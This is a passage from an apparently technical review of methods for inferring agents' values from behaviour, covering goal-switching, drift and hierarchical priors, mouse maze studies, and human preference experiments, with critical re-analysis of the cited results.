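Baker and colleagues tested what people assume about others' goals when they watch them act. Sixteen participants watched short animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. At various points along the path, they rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. In the first, the goal was fixed. In the second, the goal had some probability of changing after each move. The third allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal. The fourth was a crude rule that used only the most recent move, which is equivalent to the second model when the goal can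 change freely at every step.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

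| Task | Fixed goal | Switching goal | Subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal as the path unfolds | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a path from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The small difference between 0.97 and 0.96 in the first row comes mostly from a few trials in which a wall with a gap in it stood between the alien and its goals, and the alien walked round the wall. If it had been heading for goal B, it would have gone through the gap. Its next few moves fitted A and B equally well, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely, so they were remembering the detour. The last-move rule couldn't reproduce this. When the alien then turned towards B, people immediately rated B as more likely. The switching model did the same, but the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher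 probability.

The fixed-goal model can explain a change of direction only as noise. It matched people best when β was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the switching model. An observer who rules out changes of goal has to assume that the agent acts more randomly, which is what the lower β represents.

People seemed to assume different levels of goal stability in different tasks. The best-fitting probability of a goal change was 0.25 per move in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have encouraged people to think of goals as changing. They had also told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have made the aliens seem more erratic.

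In the third experiment, some aliens made a detour through the same spot from several different starting places. A switching model explains each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes in future. People instead inferred that the alien had the same lasting plan on every trip, with a stop at that spot. They did so more readily when the detour was longer or when more paths included it.

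In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also had the highest marginal likelihood for the paths they saw. The switching model beat the subgoal model by about 10 log units in the first experiment but lost to it by 58 in the third. So people may be choosing a value structure to suit the evidence, much as a Bayesian observer would. However, the experimenters drew the paths, and the mazes were very simple. The experiments also tested only what observers assume about others' values, not whether those values are stable.

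### Drifting goals in a maze

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) applied a drift prior to recordings of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink from a port at one of the dead ends, while ten others were not short of water and had no port.

Giving every location its own reward at every second would leave far too much to estimate. The model instead uses the familiar weighted sum, but with weights that vary over time:

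R at time t = w₁(t) × φ₁ + … + w_K(t) × φ_K

Each φ is a *goal map*, which gives a reward to every location and never changes. Each weight w(t) follows a random walk. Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated grid with 25 squares and 50 time steps, where using two goal maps reduces the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150. The algorithm improves the maps while holding the weights fixed, then the weights while holding the maps fixed, and repeats.

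Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice. One put a large reward at the water port, and the other put a large reward at the entrance, where the home cage was. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the water port. The mice that were not thirsty also had a home map, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues call "explore", made leaving home attractive and spread reward over much of the maze. For both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward function.

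This is good evidence against a reward function that depends on location alone and stays fixed for a whole trip, but weaker evidence for smooth drift. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out about 200 similar trajectories from each group, then fitted a single time course to all of them. Even if every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, some after four seconds and some after eight, the shared water weight would decline gradually, because at each moment it would reflect both mice that had switched and mice that had not.

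### Sudden switches between a few reward functions

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models the change as abrupt. Its method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, assumes that an animal has a small number of reward functions and that exactly one is active at a time. A table gives the probability that the animal stays with the current one or moves to each of the others. The observer chooses the number of reward functions but not the switching rate. Starting from a guess at the reward functions and the table, the algorithm calculates the probability that each reward function was active at each step, uses those probabilities to re-estimate both, and repeats.

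On the same maze data, the method predicted held-out trajectories better than the drift model, and its advantage grew as both models were given more reward functions or maps. Two reward functions gave the best BIC for each group. Zhu and colleagues call those of the thirsty mice "thirsty" and "tired". Both were persistent, but a mouse was more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back. In the other group, a mouse was more likely to leave the exploring reward function at the next step than to keep it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes these changes better than a smooth curve. However, their own estimate of thirst also falls gradually when averaged over all the trajectories, as one would expect if mice switch at different times.

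The comparison does not isolate the effect of modelling switches instead of drift. Zhu and colleagues also ran both methods on a simulated grid where the agent sometimes gave up on its goal after hitting a barrier. Their method did better even when each model had only one reward function and allowed no change, so part of its advantage comes from a better way of solving the inference problem. The simulated agent also switched abruptly by design. Loosening the drift prior by raising σ from 0.01 to 10 made little difference to the drift model's predictions once it had enough trajectories, and did not make it a good model of switching.

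A prior that favours few goals does not necessarily favour few switches between them. Michini and How's method assigns each action to a goal using a Chinese restaurant process, with a setting α that controls how readily it introduces a new goal. This prior ignores the order of the actions, so a record that alternates between two goals at every step has the same prior probability as one that switches once, halfway through. Zhu and colleagues say that priors of this kind often produce redundant goals and rapid switching between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) extends the method with priors that let an action's goal depend on when and where the agent took it.

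Later work has not settled whether switching or drift is the better description. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, keep abrupt switches but let their probability depend on the animal's location. A mouse at the water port that has just drunk will probably look for something else to do, while one that has been away for a while may be thirsty again. They also let the reward depend on the last few locations, not just the current one. Their model includes hierarchical inverse Q-learning as a special case, and it outperformed versions without this dependence on history on two real animal datasets.

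Whether an agent's values appear stable can depend on how the model describes its situation. If the description includes how long ago a mouse drank, one unchanging reward function can make water attractive at noon and uninteresting a minute later, once the mouse has drunk. If the description includes only the mouse's location, the reward function must change to explain the same behaviour.

In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue for smooth change, although several of them also worked on the switching model. They describe behaviour as a blend of reusable "motifs", with weights that follow a random walk. In video of freely moving mice, this model matched human labels such as grooming better than three alternatives did, including a leading method that divides behaviour into separate segments. But a motif here is a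 pattern of movement, and a mouse's movements could easily change smoothly while its goals change abruptly. The researchers did not try to recover rewards from the video. They did for the maze data, but first divided the trajectories into separate water-seeking, home-seeking and exploring modes.

### The fewest changes that fit

Each of these methods requires choosing in advance what form the change takes. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) start with every sequence of reward functions that could explain the behaviour, then look for the one with the fewest changes.

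Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy exactly at every time step up to a final one, and that the agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1. Write πₜ(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s at time t, and Vₜ(s) for how well placed the agent is in that state, given all the rewards still to come. Under the softmax rule, the log-probability of an action is its Q minus V. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

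rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ × (expected Vₜ₊₁ in the next state)

The observer can choose any numbers for V, as long as V is zero after the final step, and the formula returns rewards that reproduce the policy exactly. This is the potential shaping described earlier, except that the observer can now choose V separately for each time step. On a grid with 25 squares, five actions and 50 time steps, the observer has to find 6,250 rewards and can freely choose 1,250 numbers for V.

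The stability prior selects the choices of V for which rₜ stays the same for as long as possible. If rₜ is never allowed to change, the 6,250 equations must hold with only 125 rewards and the 1,250 values of V to adjust, which is impossible for most changing policies. However, an agent's policy can change even when its reward function is fixed, because near the end it has little time left to reach a distant goal.

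Minimising the number of changes is usually a hard problem, because the possible combinations of switch times multiply quickly. Shehab and colleagues solve it exactly by working backwards:

1. Start at the final time step and find the longest stretch ending there that a single reward function can explain. Each attempt means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points finds the earliest one quickly.
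2. Record a switch at the start of that stretch.
3. Treat the step before it as the new end point and repeat until reaching the beginning.

Whether one reward function can explain a stretch doesn't depend on what comes afterwards, so when we take the longest stretch each time, choices made for later steps can't spoil the fit of earlier ones. If a later choice changes V at the end of a stretch, we can add the same amount to V at every step of that stretch. This alters the reward function by the same shaping term at every step, so it stays constant across the stretch. (The proof in the paper adjusts the reward only at the last step, which would make the reward function change there, but the result holds if the adjustment is made at every step.)

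No other solution can use fewer switches than the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm's last stretch runs from step 41 to the end because no single reward function explains steps 40 to the end. Any other solution must also have a switch at step 41 or later, so its next stretch back ends at the same step as the algorithm's or at a later one. A reward function that explains a long stretch explains every part of it, so the other solution's stretch can't reach further back than the algorithm's. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stretch, so the other solution needs at least as many switches. This guarantee covers only the number of switches. The true switches may come later than the ones the algorithm reports, and within each stretch the reward function is still ambiguous in the usual way.

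In the tests, the simulated agent's reward function changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given the exact policy. When policies were estimated from recorded behaviour, Shehab and colleagues allowed each log-probability to lie anywhere within a margin of error, which can make the algorithm miss a change. It needed eight million trajectories to find all five changes every time. On average, it found 4.1 with two million trajectories, two with 400,000 and 1.1 with 200,000. Ashwood and colleagues, by comparison, had about 200 trajectories for each group of mice.

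The algorithm reported too few switches, but never too many. Shehab and colleagues correctly describe this as a preference for simpler explanations when the data are uncertain. But the agent had changed its reward function five times, so a report of one change in a small data set should be treated as very weak evidence that there was only one.

### Few features instead of few changes

Shehab and colleagues' second prior lets rewards change at every step, provided that they are always mixtures of a few shared features. The reward functions can be arranged in a table with one column per time step. If every column is a weighted sum of the same two goal maps, the table has *rank* two, however erratically the weights change. The observer looks for the lowest-rank table that explains the policy. Unlike the drift model, this method doesn't require the observer to specify the number of maps or how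 smoothly their weights change.

Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value measures how much one independent pattern contributes to the table. Like the Laplace prior, minimising this sum pushes small contributions to exactly zero.

They tested it on a grid with a home square and a water square, whose weights followed random walks. The method recovered both maps more cleanly than the drift model, although the drift model was given far fewer trajectories because it could not handle as many. They then inferred rewards again, this time from the exact policy, and moved them to grids with new barriers or with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The table shows how well each reward function predicted an agent with the true rewards. Numbers closer to zero are better.

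| Basis for prediction | New barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few shared features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

With new barriers, both the drift model and the fixed-reward method did worse than assuming that the agent would carry on as before. The fixed-reward method did so despite having been given the true features. The low-rank method came close to the true rewards in both grids, even though the weights drifted and only the drift model was built to assume this.

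The two approaches also differ in what they assume the agent knows. Ashwood and colleagues assume that mice plan at each moment as if their current weights would last for ever, while Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent knows its whole future schedule of rewards. If an agent sets off for water before it is thirsty, its values must already have changed under the first model, but under the second it could be planning ahead.

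### Choosing how much change to allow

An observer mistakes real change for noise if its stability prior is too strong, and noise for change if the prior is too weak. Two twenty-week records show how much each error worsens the observer's predictions. In the first, the shopper always cares about hens but buys caged eggs every fourth week, about as often as the softmax rule predicts. The second is the earlier record of ten free-range weeks followed by ten caged ones. The table gives each record's log-probability under the switching model, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the observer assigned to each purchase before seeing it.

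| Weekly probability of a switch | Steady but careless | Changed halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.0 | −16.3 |
| 5% | −12.6 | −10.0 |
| 50% | −13.9 | −13.9 |

Allowing a 5% chance of change makes the steady record about half as probable but the changed record about 500 times more probable, so a little flexibility helps much more when values change than it hurts when they don't. It still produces false alarms. A shopper whose concern for hens never wavers has a better than even chance of buying caged eggs three weeks running at some point in a year, and an observer using 5% would then think for a while that she had probably stopped caring.

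The observer can set c or σ by cross-validation, as Ashwood and colleagues did for σ and the number of goal maps, holding out a fifth of the trajectories. What to hold out depends on the purpose. If the observer hides single weeks at random, the purchases on either side reveal much about the hidden ones, so the test measures how well the model fills gaps. To test how well it forecasts, the observer should hide everything after a certain date and predict it. To test whether different animals or trips share the same pattern of change, the observer should hide whole trajectories.

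Held-out data can't always show which setting is best. In Zhu and colleagues' test, settings of σ across a thousandfold range gave similar predictions. A record without any changes also gives little information about what will happen when one comes. An observer who tuned c on the steady shopper's twenty weeks would set it to zero. If the shopper then stopped caring about hens, she would have to buy caged eggs for ten weeks in a row before the observer became undecided about whether she cared.

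## Assuming that the same values apply across situations and people

Four purchases are weak evidence of how much one shopper cares about hens. The observer may also have records of hundreds of other shoppers, but how much those should count depends on how alike people's values are. The same problem arises when combining one shopper's purchases at home and at work, because the shopper's values may differ between the two settings.

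A *hierarchical prior* lets the observer learn from the data how alike people's values are. It assumes that each person's value comes from a group distribution, and the observer jointly estimates the individual values and the distribution's average and spread. For one person in many situations, the group is the set of situations.

### Partial pooling

Suppose people's values vary around a group mean with variance t², and each purchase gives a noisy reading of one person's value, with noise variance s². If both distributions are Gaussian, the best estimate after n readings lies between the group mean and the person's own average:

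estimate = group mean + weight × (own average − group mean)

weight = t² / (t² + s²/n)

This is *partial pooling*. The person's own data get more weight when people differ more from each other, when the readings are less noisy, and when there are more readings. The table shows the estimate for a shopper whose own average is £1.00, in a group with a mean of £0.20, when s² = 1.

| Variance between people (t²) | Purchases (n) | Weight on her own data | Estimate |
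|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | £0.60 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | £0.23 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.80 | £0.84 |

The last row shows that enough data can overcome even a strong expectation that people are alike. With only four purchases, that expectation also makes the observer much more confident, even if the shopper is unusual and the estimate is far off. The estimate of £0.23 has a standard deviation of £0.10, compared with £0.35 for the estimate of £0.60. If the shopper's true value is £1, it is nearly eight standard deviations above the estimate of £0.23.

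The observer can estimate t² from the variance of shoppers' averages. Real differences between people contribute t² to this variance, and noise contributes s²/n, which is 0.25 with four purchases each. If the variance is 0.50, t² is about 0.25, and if it is 0.26, t² is about 0.01. This works well with 500 shoppers, when the standard error of the variance is about 6% of its size. With five shoppers it is about 70%, and the observer can hardly tell the two cases apart. Observers often see one person in only about five situations, so their conclusions then depend mostly on their prior assumptions about t².

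Setting t² to zero gives everyone the same value, and a very large t² means estimating each person's value separately, so partial pooling lies between the one-value and three-value models of the shopper at home, at work and travelling. Complete pooling, where t² is zero, can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers estimated one route-preference function for Google Maps from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

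### Pooling whole reward functions

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extended the idea from single values to whole reward functions. In its model, each demonstration has its own reward function and its own β, and the observer learns the distributions they come from. The same mathematics covers one agent doing several tasks and several agents doing the same task with different preferences. Rewards must add up to 1 across the states, so larger rewards can't compensate for a smaller β.

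They tested the hierarchical model on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration of each, and compared it with their earlier model, which assumes that all demonstrations share a reward function. With 20 tasks, the shared-reward model's policies outperformed the noisy demonstrator, and the hierarchical model's policies were clearly better than both. The gap between the models widened as tasks were added. The hierarchical model learned more about the distribution of tasks, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse because it had to fit one reward function to a growing number of different ones.

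The test favoured the hierarchical model because the simulated reward functions came from the kind of distribution the model assumes. The test also scored policies rather than the accuracy of the inferred rewards, and Choi and Kim's grid experiments showed that inaccurate rewards can produce good policies.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also found the softmax rule awkward and hard to justify. In a second model, the observer first infers the agent's policy from its actions, then calculates how much worse that policy would do than the best possible policy under each candidate reward function. The observer gives more weight to reward functions for which this loss is small. It therefore needs a prior on how close to optimal the agent is, instead of an exact formula for the agent's errors. With long demonstrations, this method needed far fewer samples than the softmax version.

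### When people fall into groups

A Gaussian group distribution is misleading when people come in distinct types. Suppose half of all shoppers value hen welfare at £0 and half at £2, so the mean is £1 and t² is 1. A new shopper's four purchases average £1.60. Partial pooling pulls the estimate of her value down towards the mean, to £1.48. An observer who knows about the two types would calculate that this average is about 120 times more likely from a £2 shopper than from a £0 shopper, and would raise the estimate to £1.98.

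A *mixture model* represents such types as distinct reward functions, with each person or trajectory belonging to one of them. In a 2011 method by Monica Babes and colleagues, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf discuss, the observer has to choose the number of reward functions. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 by grouping trajectories with a Chinese restaurant process, the same prior that can group a shopper's settings. The number of groups can then grow with the data, but only slowly. In the simplest version, the expected number of groups is about 5 for 100 people and about 7.5 for 1,000. An observer who sees a new trajectory can assign it to an existing group and use what is already known about that group's reward function, or start a new group if none fits.

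### Carrying values over within one agent

An observer can assume that an agent wants the same things in every situation without assuming that other agents want them too. Developmental psychologists have found that infants do roughly this. Infants expect an agent to go for the same object as before, but they don't expect a newcomer to want that object.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark turns such findings into a test for computer models. Each episode has eight trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by a test trial. For example, an agent might choose a blue object over a red one eight times and then choose the red one. The model should rate this ending as less plausible than one in which the agent chooses the blue object again.

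Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) built a model for this test in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It gives each agent its own preferences among objects and its own β, which they call efficiency. The model carries both over to the agent's later trials but starts afresh with a new agent. If the prior is uniform over the possible preferences between two objects, eight blue choices raise the probability of a ninth blue choice to 9/10, while the probability that a new agent chooses blue stays at 1/2. The model removes out-of-reach objects from the agent's options, so an agent that takes the red object when the blue one is out of reach has not revealed a preference for red.

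Guessing at random which ending is more plausible would be right 50% of the time. The Bayesian model was right in 99.7% of the preference tasks and 99.2% of those involving a second agent. The three neural-network baselines scored between 26% and 48% on the first and about 50% on the second. They did slightly better than the Bayesian model on a few of the simpler subtasks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to the structure they built into the model. The benchmark tests for the same structure, so the high scores show that these assumptions are enough to reproduce the benchmark's expectations. The scores don't show that infants calculate anything similar, or that real agents' preferences carry over in this way. The hierarchy is also shallower than in the shopper example, because what the model learns about one agent doesn't change its expectations about the next.

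### Reusing a few value profiles

An agent may also have a few sets of values that it reuses across situations. If there are three values in each of 20 situations, a model that treats every situation separately needs 60 numbers. If the agent has only three sets of values, the model needs nine numbers, plus a label for each situation identifying which set applies. The labels take about 32 bits in total.

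In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, Poschl (2025) calls such a set a *value profile*. It contains the agent's preferences over outcomes, its habitual tendencies towards particular actions, and a precision, which plays the role of β. Each profile belongs to a context that the agent can't observe directly. If there are two contexts and the agent is 70% sure it is in the first, it gives the first context's profile a weight of 70% and the second's a weight of 30%.

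Poschl simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two levers or asked for a hint, which was right 85% of the time. In the volatile context, the better lever paid out 70% of the time, and the levers swapped places every ten trials. In the stable context, the better lever paid out 90% of the time and stayed in the same place. The agents had one profile for each context and preferred hints more strongly in the volatile one.

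Poschl compared models by AIC, a score similar to BIC but with a fixed penalty of 2 for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. On data from agents with profiles, the profile model scored 72.8, a model whose precision varied with the agent's uncertainty scored 161.7, and a model with a fixed precision scored 180.7. On data from agents with a fixed precision, the profile model scored worst, at 52.9, compared with 9.0 for the fixed-precision model.

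Poschl takes the second result as evidence that the profile model doesn't do better just because it is more flexible. That is fair, but the penalty for its three extra parameters explains only 6 of the 44 points. The rest comes from its worse predictions, probably because every version of the profile model that Poschl tried had some built-in leaning towards hints.

The parameter estimates are less convincing. The true precisions were 2 and 4, but in a representative run the fit gave 5 for both profiles every time. Poschl concludes that the agent adapts to its context mainly through its leanings towards actions, not its precision. But the search covered only precisions of 1, 2.5 and 5, so it could not have found the true values. It also fixed the leaning towards hints at six times as strong in the volatile profile as in the stable one, so the difference that Poschl's conclusion relies on was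 an assumption of the fit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reusing *values* in the sense of how much an agent cares about outcomes. The simulated profiles differed in their habits and precision, and the study included no people or animals.

### When a second environment settles the question

Assuming that values stay the same across situations makes estimates less noisy. It can also rule out reward functions that no amount of data from one situation could rule out. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a softmax agent's reward function up to a constant if the same function produces behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments.

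In the earlier formula for the rewards that reproduce a softmax policy (with β = 1), the observer could choose any number V for each state. Two environments give two such formulas, and if the reward function r is the same in both, they must agree for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected V₁ in the next state) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected V₂ in the next state)

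Each side of the equation uses the transition probabilities of its own environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for the 20 unknown values of V₁ and V₂. If the environments differ enough, the equations leave only one degree of freedom, a constant that can be added to every reward.

The earlier pair of agents, one that enjoys being in B and one that likes arriving there, for example, act identically when γ = 0.9 but differently when both ignore the future entirely (γ = 0). The first agent gets 1 for being in B whatever it does next, so it has no reason to prefer any action and moves at random. The second still gets 9 for moving from A to B, so it goes there 99.99% of the time.

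Some differences between environments don't help the observer infer an agent's values. If a house has two wings with no door between them, adding 5 to every reward in the east wing would not change the agent's behaviour in either wing. Rearranging the furniture or watching a more patient agent would not reveal which wing the agent prefers, so the observer would have to open a door between the wings.

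The argument depends on r being the same in both environments. If the agent could have a different reward function in each, the two formulas would not have to agree, and the observer could again choose V₁ and V₂ separately. In the example, the agent might have liked arriving at B when γ was 0.9 and cared about nothing when γ was 0.

The observer can partly test this assumption. In the 10-state example, 19 of the 40 equations are enough to find the unknowns, and the observer can use the other 21 to check whether one reward function fits both environments. If none does, the agent's values may have changed, but the observer may also have the wrong β, discount factor or choice rule. The check also misses some changes in values. If the agent's reward function in the second environment differs only by potential shaping for that environment, the change doesn't affect its behaviour there.

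An observer seldom knows two discount factors for the same person, so in practice they might compare a patient person with an impatient one. This requires assuming that the two people have the same reward function, which is harder to believe than that one person has the same values in two places. A hierarchical prior could allow their reward functions to differ slightly, but the conclusions would then depend on the assumed size of t².

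### Inferring values from other values

Pooling and mixtures help when the observer has seen somebody make a similar choice. But people also care about many outcomes they have never had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. We can be confident that a stranger feels this way without seeing him run from a scorpion, because we assume he values his health and knows that scorpions sting.

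De Font-Reaulx argues that a few basic values can generate many particular ones in this way. A person values an outcome partly for itself and partly for the difference it makes to other things that she values:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact on x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't, and this simplifies to

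Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the ones the person herself believes. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman, Miriam, gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose catching flu has a value of −100 for her, avoiding it has a value of 0, and she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If she were already immune, the value of vaccination would be 0.

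The observer can also infer Miriam's values from her choice. If she accepts a cost of 3 to get vaccinated, avoiding flu must be worth at least 50 to her. This calculation only works if the observer knows how much she believes vaccination reduces her risk. If she thinks it cuts her risk by just one percentage point, avoiding flu must be worth at least 300. Her choice depends on the value of avoiding flu multiplied by the change in risk, so a stronger belief in the vaccine has the same effect on her behaviour as a stronger dislike of flu. Asking her what she believes would help, as would watching her choose between vaccines whose effectiveness she knows.

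These have to be beliefs about causes. If mostly high-risk people get vaccinated, vaccinated people may catch flu more often than others even though the vaccine works. In the full version of the formula, De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces the simple conditional probabilities with the probabilities the person would expect if someone made o happen. The sum should also cover only direct effects. Miriam's value for avoiding flu already includes the work she would miss, so adding a separate term for missed work would count it twice.

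De Font-Reaulx objects that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This is true if the model has no state for having flu. If the model includes that state, and its transition probabilities match her beliefs, the observer can explain the vaccination as a way to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. The difficulty is that the observer has to decide in advance which consequences to include.

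As a simplicity prior, this approach moves some of the complexity from values to beliefs. Three basic values and a model of how the world works could replace a list of a thousand particular values. This simplifies the observer's task if the person's beliefs are mostly common knowledge, because the observer needs that information for other purposes. It helps less if her beliefs are unusual, because the observer then has to learn them too.

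The paper contains no experiment, and its strongest examples involve health and safety, which nearly everyone values. It shows how basic values can generate others, but not how few basic values people have. De Font-Reaulx also says people care about burgers, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger, and it is much less obvious which basic values would let an observer predict all three.

### Learning weights on a list of named values

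A more practical approach starts with a list of values, such as comfort and sustainability, and learns how much weight each person gives them. Its results are easy to interpret, unlike those of the low-rank method, which infers its own features. But it can't discover a value that isn't on the list.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer agents' values in two steps. First, they learn what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. They assume everyone agrees on these meanings. Then they use each agent's behaviour to infer how much weight it gives each value. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that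 gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability totals −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so it takes the slower highway route even though efficiency is its most important value.

In a simulation of firefighters who balanced professional procedure against saving lives no matter what, the method recovered the weights they gave to each almost exactly. It was less accurate for simulated drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights produced the same routes, apart from ties. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the driver's choices could not show which of the two mattered.

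A Laplace prior would not help here, because the weights always add up to 1, so every combination gets the same penalty. A prior that gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero would favour the correct answer for this driver, but could wrongly remove sustainability for a driver who cares about it a little. More varied roads would be better, particularly where the fastest route uses the most fuel. Even then, leaving a value out of the model could distort the results. For example, the simulation treats fast roads as less comfortable, so a driver who avoids them out of fear would appear to care about comfort.

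For a whole society, the observer also has to decide how many sets of weights to allow. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents reported which behaviour they preferred and which better served each value. The algorithm sorted them into groups with shared weights. It found four or five groups among firefighters with five different sets of weights, and predicted 97% of their held-out preferences. Among simulated drivers with 14 sets of weights, it found only four to six groups but still predicted 91%. Agents with slightly different weights make mostly the same choices, so a few groups can predict behaviour well without revealing how many sets of weights there are.

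The best evidence from real people comes from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two journeys. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) explains these choices with weights on time, cost and comfort. One set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, two sets matched 81.5% and three matched 84.5%. Going from one set to three added about one matched choice for every three travellers. The algorithm puts each traveller in whichever group fits best, so some improvement would be likely even without real groups. It also used as many groups as it was allowed, up to 12. Two groups scored best on the researchers' index, which rewards a good fit and clear differences between groups, but the researchers chose three because two barely improved on one.

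Of the three groups, one had about 262 travellers who mainly valued comfort, one had 88 who mainly valued time, and one had 38 who mainly valued cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

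But those differences may be between situations rather than people. The same woman might care about time on a business trip and about cost on a shopping trip, but the data include only one purpose for each traveller, so they can't show this. If her employer pays for the business trip, she could also choose an expensive train without caring any less about money. To tell these explanations apart, the observer would need to see the same people travelling for different purposes and know who paid for each ticket.

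## What studies of people show about the number and stability of values

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people have few values and whether those values last, as the usual prior assumes. Even in a game with two players and four payoffs, the evidence supports estimates of two to seven values.

### How many values one simple choice reveals

In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025, revised 2026), 73 students chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points with another student, such as 4 for the chooser and 2 for the other, or 3 each. The other student had no say. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. The students alternated between choosing and predicting each other's choices.

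The researchers compared 526 reward functions, built by switching 17 features on or off. One feature adds a weight on the other person's payoff, another separates the dislike of being behind from the dislike of being ahead, and another allows rewards to be nonlinear. They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

The winning function uses seven numbers for each person. Four are weights on her own payoff, the other person's payoff (altruism), being behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt). The other three are exponents, which set whether each extra point of her own payoff, the other person's payoff or inequality counts for more or less than the one before. Six functions that economists and psychologists have used for decades all scored at least 1,800 points worse.

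The average weights were 0.68 for a student's own payoff, 0.05 for altruism, 0.26 for guilt and 0.02 for envy. The exponent on own payoff was 0.83, so each extra point counted for slightly less than the one before. The exponents on altruism and inequality were 1.34 and 1.38, so large gifts and large gaps counted disproportionately. A third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and one in nine did so on their own.

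The choice of seven numbers depends heavily on how many fitted numbers the BIC penalizes. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of seven to each student, 511 in all, but their BIC penalizes only seven. Their penalty implies about 94 responses per student. Because only a student's own responses bear on her numbers, the last column below applies a penalty of ln 94 to every number fitted to every student. Lower scores are better.

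| Numbers per person | Misfit (−2 × log-likelihood) | Published BIC | BIC charging for every person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,548 | 6,557 | 6,880 |
| 2 | 5,864 | 5,882 | 6,528 |
| 3 | 5,529 | 5,555 | 6,525 |
| 4 | 5,315 | 5,350 | 6,642 |
| 5 | 5,257 | 5,301 | 6,916 |
| 6 | 5,195 | 5,248 | 7,186 |
| 7 | 5,051 | 5,113 | 7,374 |

The stricter count favours two or three numbers. AIC, which has a smaller penalty, favours four when parameters are counted in the same way. The stricter count is probably too strict, because people resemble one another, and under partial pooling 73 similar sets of numbers are less flexible than 511 unrelated numbers. A hierarchical fit might well fall in between.

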